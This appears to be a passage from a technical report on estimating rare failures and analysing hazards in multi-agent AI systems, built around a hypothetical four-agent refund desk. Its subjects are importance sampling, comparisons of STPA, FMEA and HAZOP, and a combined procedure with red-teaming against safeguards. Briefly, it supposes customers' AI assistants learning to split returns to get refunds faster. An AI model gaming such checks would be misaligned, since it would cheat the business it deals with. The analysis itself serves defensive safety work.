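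To estimate such probabilities, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that harmful responses became more common. They then weighted each response x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For particular tokens with less than a one in ten million chance of appearing, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is counted. The estimates were still rough. For events this rare in GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

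The weights multiply from token to token, so they become unstable over long outputs. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight is about 17,000, and one such response can dominate the estimate. The altered model may also produce only some kinds of failure. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a blog post about a related method, describes a model that can insult people with either of two words. If the altered model makes only one of them more common, the estimate will miss insults that use the other.

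Yang and colleagues used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and considered one fixed input at a time. Companies that rent a model usually can't alter it, and they may not be able to see the probabilities they need. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and regularly shift effort to partly written responses that seem to be heading towards the failure. But they identify those responses from the model's internal activity, which a vendor may not reveal either.

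### Extrapolating from near failures

Extrapolation can warn of failures that never appeared in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability, however small, that each test input produces the unwanted behaviour, then examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of inputs increases.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one input in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) approximately follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one message in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of making the intake agent lose a condition, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻² probability. Using base-10 logs, −log Q(n) has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving, the worst message in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the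 worst in 100,000 about 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32%.

They fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it. When they used 900 harmful requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model, which takes much less computation than running an agent thousands of times.

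The forecast assumes that the test contains the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be far too low if a rare kind is missing. For all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, but a company that rents its model usually can't train it this way.

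This is a serious weakness for interaction failures, which often depend on an unusual coincidence. If a test set contains no two-item returns, the intake agent's results on one-item returns are weak evidence about split refunds. Extrapolation is more promising for the lost condition, because messages probably range gradually from clear to confusing.

### Estimates for several agents

Jones and colleagues, like the later studies of rare events, worked with one model or agent at a time, and nobody seems to have published such a forecast for a composed system. Multiplying the results for individual agents won't produce one, because agents often fail together. Tunctürk and colleagues note that even agents built on different models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data.

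Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest reliability consistent with how often agents succeeded together in measured runs, without assuming that agents fail independently. For a four-stage pipeline, this lower bound was only 24.6% with ten measurements and 41.2% with fourteen. They also prove that if a team assumes the wrong pattern of dependence, collecting more data can make it more confident in a wrong answer.

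A team can reduce the number of runs it needs by testing in stages. Suppose the intake agent loses the condition in 1% of cases, and the policy agent fails to ask about it in 10% of those, for an overall rate of one in 1,000. The team could run the intake agent on 1,000 messages, save the ten or so summaries that lack the condition, and run the policy agent 30 times on each. The team can multiply the two measured rates without assuming independence because the policy agent is tested on summaries the intake agent produced. But 300 runs on ten summaries provide much less information than 300 independent runs, so the team should collect more summaries before adding repeats.

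### When test results expire

These estimates apply to only one version of the system. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence expires when a model, data source or tool changes, and that teams should record every change and retest whatever it affects. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even if the team changes nothing, because the agent's surroundings also change.

Results for several agents together go out of date especially quickly, because a change to any of them can affect the outcome. If each of the refund desk's four agents changes once every four weeks, at evenly spaced times, the joint results are out of date after a week. At an assumed ten cents a run, 30,000 new runs each week would cost $156,000 a year.

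Some results, such as tests of the payment tool's running total, remain valid after a model update because the new model doesn't alter the tool's code. A sensible first check after an update is to rerun every failure the team has already found and do a few hundred runs of the scenarios and covering array.

The shop could then send 5% of its real customer messages, or 500 a day, to the new version. Six days without a failure would bring the upper bound on the failure rate to about one in 1,000. This test wouldn't rule out a retry storm, because a version that retries too often may look harmless while it handles only 5% of the traffic. The team has to test the new version at full load before switching everyone to it.

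## Direct comparisons of the methods and ways to combine them

Few teams can use every method in full, so it would help to know which one finds the most hazards. Several studies have compared the methods directly, but most measured something easier to measure than coverage, such as the length of each method's hazard list or how willing people were to use the method.

### STPA against FMEA

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, asked 21 students to write software safety requirements for three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time. They had two hours of training in each method.

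| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA came first, but the first column compares only the lengths of the lists. Its figures add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement produced by two methods was counted twice, and there was no independent list of the requirements that each system needed. STPA lists were about 36% longer than FMEA lists, but the groups also spent 23% more time on them, which could explain much of the lead. STPA and FMEA were close on types of requirement. Part of the classification came from a book by Leveson, which may have favoured STPA.

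Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA in about the same time and found 21. Together they found 30 different hazards: 11 that both found, 11 that only STPA found, and 8 that only FMEA found. (Sulaman and colleagues put the overlap at 13, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each cover two from the FMEA.)

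The study concluded that STPA and FMEA gave similar results, but STPA produced more detailed causes, especially for missing and late messages. STPA also found two hazards that FMEA missed, both involving interactions between components, while FMEA found none that STPA missed. This is the most relevant result for composed AI systems, but two hazards are very little evidence.

The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both researchers missed. The FMEA list has 19 entries if two FMEA hazards that match the same STPA hazard are counted as one. The estimated total is then 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, so about 8 hazards were on neither list. That is plausible, since neither list included any human error.

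In a review of FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and fault trees for nuclear control systems, Teikari reports that STPA has found faults in some systems that the older methods missed, but calls for more independent experience with it. Independence matters because STPA's developers ran some of the favourable comparisons themselves. In one, described by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues used STPA to find hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the industry's standard process had omitted.

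### Two teams using the same method

A study with one analyst per method can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The SAM demonstrator project, in healthcare guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, warns that no comparison can fully avoid this problem. Different analysts notice different things, and an analyst who tries several methods on one system learns more about the system with each one. Participants may also think of a hazard for reasons unrelated to the method.

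There is some evidence that the results of an analysis depend on who does it. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two teams, with 14 members in all, that separately applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics at two English hospitals. The teams described the same main steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists, or 20% of the 83 different failures they found. The overlap was higher, at 37% of hazards, in the collision avoidance study, where two people used different methods (STPA and FMEA). The two studies covered very different subjects, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that the choice of method caused most of the differences between the STPA and FMEA lists.

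Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. Capture-recapture gives a similar figure. It puts the total at 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which the teams found 56%. The two percentages may be close by chance, because 22 incidents are few and staff don't report everything. But both suggest that two multidisciplinary teams missed around two-fifths of the possible failures.

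A HAZOP team would probably have thought of omitted doses, because the method's first guide word is "no". An STPA team probably would have too, because STPA includes checking what happens when a command isn't given. Reading the incident reports first would also have worked. For the refund desk, the equivalent of those reports is old customer complaints.

The evidence on how well HAZOP studies agree is mixed. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019) compares studies of two industrial processes, each operated at several sites. Hazards were recognised by only one site as often as by all of them. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports much closer agreement from experiments in which two equally expert teams studied the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy gives no counts,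 and its figures assume experienced teams with good documents, so they are probably close to the best case.

It also describes another gap as more serious. It reports that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, such as during start-up, shutdown and maintenance, but that more than 80% of the HAZOPs audited don't cover those periods properly. For the refund desk, such periods would include the hour when a new model version goes live and the morning after the notes store is restored from a backup.

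STPA has less evidence of this kind. Diemert and Weber describe the study that would be needed, in which several analysts apply STPA independently and compare their results, but did not carry it out. They note that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, which affects every later step. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that STPA suited the task well, but that completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination.

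### Ratings of the methods

Sun, Li and Zio (2022) evaluated all four desk methods for a car's automatic emergency brakes in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, using a standard model of why people accept and use a technology. They also discussed how to combine the methods.

Acceptance matters because busy people abandon methods they find impractical. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA but completed only 8 analyses, and they dropped 7 topics because participants had no time. However, ease of use is a poor guide to coverage. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students found all three methods about equally easy to use, even though the STPA lists were nearly twice as long as those from fault trees.

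Kaloudi and Li (2021), in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, rated four methods on seven sources of emergent risk in a swarm of drones. They based the ratings on published research and did not try the methods on a swarm. The methods were:

- STPA-SafeSec, a version of STPA that also covers security
- FMVEA, a version of FMEA that also covers attacks
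- Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of causes
- a general framework for analysing risk and vulnerability

Only STPA-SafeSec dealt well with tightly connected parts, feedback loops and changes over time, but it could not represent uncertainty or a component that might hide information, such as software based on a neural network. Bayesian networks and the general framework handled both better but described a system that stays the same. FMVEA was the weakest overall because it considers components separately. None of the four methods fully covered attackers. These ratings summarise other people's opinions of the methods, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest combining STPA with measured failure rates.

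### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these comparisons involved language-model agents. Carlucci and colleagues did apply three methods to one coding agent, but they had no list of known failures to check the results against.

A nuclear industry study supported by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is a better model for comparing methods. Nine teams used methods of human reliability analysis to predict how control room crews would perform in simulated accidents, and the researchers compared the predictions with what real crews did. Several methods were each used by at least two teams, so the researchers could compare teams as well as methods.

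A similar experiment for composed AI systems could work like this:

1. Researchers build six systems of agents and plant ten failures in each, based on real incidents where possible. At least half of the failures should need two or more agents. The researchers run each system to confirm that the failures occur.
2. They randomly assign independent teams to FMEA, HAZOP, STPA, red-teaming or simulation, with equal training and equal hours. Another group gets the same hours and the design documents but no method.
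3. Judges who don't know which method a team used match its findings with the planted failures. They also run the system to check whether any other findings are real.

The group without a method is essential. Otherwise, a method could get credit for hazards that any careful reader of the design would notice.

The main obstacle is cost. Suppose one method finds 45% of the planted failures and another finds 33%, and the results of teams using the same method have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

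2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 12² ≈ 25 teams.

Six groups of 25 three-person teams, at 40 hours per person, would take 18,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work. Detecting a difference of 20 points would require only 9 teams per group. Researchers could run a pilot with language models as the analysts, but the results might not apply to people.

### What each method needs, finds and misses

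The next table compares how the methods would do on the refund desk's four failures. It is an illustration, not evidence.

| Method | Lost condition | Shared miscount | Split refund | Retry storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Yes | Only with a row for the shared model | Only if someone lists the approval rule | Only with a row for the notes store |
| HAZOP | Yes, from "part of" | Finds the miscount but overrates the audit | Only while writing down the intent | Partly, from "late" |
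| STPA | Yes | Finds the wrongful refusal, but the diagram hides the shared model | Yes | Yes |
| FRAM | Explains why it becomes more common | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably |
| Red-teaming | If testers play honest customers | If a test order arrives late enough | If a tester returns two expensive items | If testers create heavy traffic |
| Simulation | If the customers' messages are realistic | If a program checks the dates | If a program adds up the payments | If the run continues after the burst |

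The entries for red-teaming and simulation are all conditional because these methods can expose all four failures only if someone chooses the right conditions and the right failure detector. Desk analysis is a good way to choose both, which is the main argument for combining methods. The general strengths and weaknesses are as follows.

| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of components, functions and shared resources | Failures of single parts, and shared causes if they have rows | Hazards in which nothing fails |
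| HAZOP | Known channels with a clear intent | Lost, late, altered or misdirected messages | Unknown channels and combinations of deviations |
| STPA | A list of losses, a control diagram and a skilled analyst | Missing feedback, and commands that are unsafe only in some contexts | Shared models, unplanned links and how often failures occur |
| FRAM | Records of how the work is really done | Controls that weaken gradually or together | Agents that act strategically |
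| Red-teaming | A safe copy of the system and inventive testers | Weaknesses that people can exploit | Slow drift, and failures that nobody thinks to provoke |
| Simulation | A realistic environment and a failure detector | Effects of timing, load and group behaviour | Anything the detector doesn't recognise |

### A combined procedure

The comparative studies give only indirect support for mixing methods. In the collision avoidance study, adding FMEA to STPA raised the total from 22 hazards to 30. But in the hospitals, adding a second FMEA team raised the total from 50 failures to 83. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a second independent look at the system, whatever the method. A company can get both a second method and a second look by giving different methods to different people.

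A reasonable order is to start with the methods that need only a design and use their results to plan the tests.

1. **STPA.** The team lists the losses and hazards, draws the control structure and writes the constraints. The arrows in the diagram become the first list of channels for HAZOP, and the constraints later become failure detectors.
2. **HAZOP.** The team adds any channels that appear in the agents' permissions or logs but not in the diagram. It then applies the guide words to the channels linked to the worst hazards. If that is four of the refund desk's eight channels, the study takes about 18 hours instead of 37. The team also records every safeguard it is relying on.
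3. **Common-cause FMEA.** For each safeguard, the team asks what it shares with the component it is supposed to check. The result is a list of things that could fail together.
4. **Simulation.** The team injects the deviations from HAZOP as faults and makes components with a shared cause fail at the same time. Programs based on the STPA constraints check each run. The team gets failure rates, and it investigates any broken constraint that the earlier steps don't explain.
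5. **Red-teaming.** One group attacks the safeguards that worked in simulation. Another group tests the system without seeing any of the earlier analysis.
6. **Monitoring.** The same programs check real cases, and the team reopens the analysis when certain events occur.

For the refund desk, the third step might produce this table.

| Safeguard | What it should stop | What it shares with the component it checks | What it would miss |
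|---|---|---|---|
| Audit agent | Wrong decisions by the policy agent | The model and the intake agent's summary | Miscounts and lost conditions |
| Employee's approval | Large unapproved payments by the payment agent | The employee sees only what the payment agent reports | Split refunds |
| Running total in the payment tool | Large unapproved payments by the payment agent | The order number | A refund divided between two orders |

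Two of the three safeguards depend on the component they check, or on the same information that component uses. The running total is the strongest safeguard, so the red team should concentrate on ways around it.

The team can also use the second group of testers to measure how much the earlier analysis covered. If the group finds 10 failures and 7 were already on the team's list, the analysis covers about 70% of the failures that such testers can find.

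Monitoring needs rules for when to go back, and to which step.

| Event | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| A model, prompt or tool changes | Common-cause FMEA, then the tests |
| Logs show a link that isn't in the diagram | STPA and everything after it |
| A real case breaks a constraint | HAZOP for the channels involved, or STPA if every message matched its intent |
| The failure rate is well above the simulated rate | Simulation, using the real messages |
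| Several controls loosen in the same few weeks | FRAM |

FRAM comes last because it needs records of actual work, which a new system doesn't have. It could start earlier if the agents are replacing people whose work the company can study.

In this order, later steps can repeat mistakes from the first. If the control diagram leaves out the notes store, HAZOP and FMEA might leave it out too. The check against permissions and logs and the separate group of testers are meant to catch such omissions. The whole sequence also takes a lot of work, and the hospital trial shows the risk of relying on people's spare time.

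Many current systems need only a short version of the analysis. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Gradient Institute, August 2026) draws on conversations with a selection of companies, few of which had deliberately connected their agents into larger systems. In customer-facing systems, one agent typically handed the task to another once, along with the full original message. Passing on the full message greatly reduces the chance that a condition gets lost, and a single handoff leaves few channels to study.

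### Agents that belong to other people

The combined procedure assumes that one organisation can inspect and change everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes three tiers of governance, and only the first meets this assumption. The first two rows of the table summarise the tiers, and the remaining rows show what the tiers imply for each method.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
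|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs the agents | One organisation | Several organisations that accept common rules | No central authority |
| Basis for trust | Knowing where each agent came from | The shared framework or a mediator | Verification, or there is no trust |
| STPA | Covers the whole control structure | Covers the organisation's own part and the common rules | Covers the organisation's own part |
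| HAZOP | The organisation sets the intent of every channel | The parties have to agree on the intent | The organisation can only decide what it accepts and sends |
| Common-cause FMEA | The organisation can list the shared models | Partners have to disclose their models | The models are mostly unknown |
| Simulation | Uses the real agents | Uses test copies if partners supply them | Uses stand-ins for outside agents |
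| Red-teaming | Can attack the whole system | Needs the partners' permission | Can attack only the organisation's own part |
| Monitoring | Covers every log | Covers the logs that partners share | Covers one side of each exchange |

A system that uses another company's model can still be in the first tier, because the Gradient Institute treats the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But a system can leave that tier even if its owner changes nothing. The refund desk appears to belong there because the shop runs all four agents, but if a customer has an AI assistant write to the shop, the system includes an agent that the shop neither chose nor controls. The Gradient Institute warns that companies may misclassify their systems for this reason.

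Suppose the shop also lets a courier company's agent confirm when returned goods have arrived. The policy agent now relies on an agent whose instructions the shop can't read. If the courier changes its model, the shop may not know to repeat its tests. If a customer gets a refund too early, each company may have logs of only part of what happened. A contract can help with these problems by requiring a scan of the parcel before any confirmation, notice of model changes, a shared record of messages and a test copy of the courier's agent.

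The shop has no such contract with its customers' assistants. If thousands of them run on the same model and learn that returning two items in one message gets a refund faster, they might all start doing it in the same week, without any attack or any contact between them. The shop can simulate this with stand-ins, but it can't know how closely those stand-ins resemble the real assistants.

In this tier, the most dependable protections work regardless of what the other side does. The payment tool's running total still stops a split refund on one order, whoever wrote the request. An instruction to report large refunds works only for agents that receive and follow it. If customers' assistants start a retry storm, the shop can limit how many requests it accepts, but it can't make the assistants wait longer before retrying.
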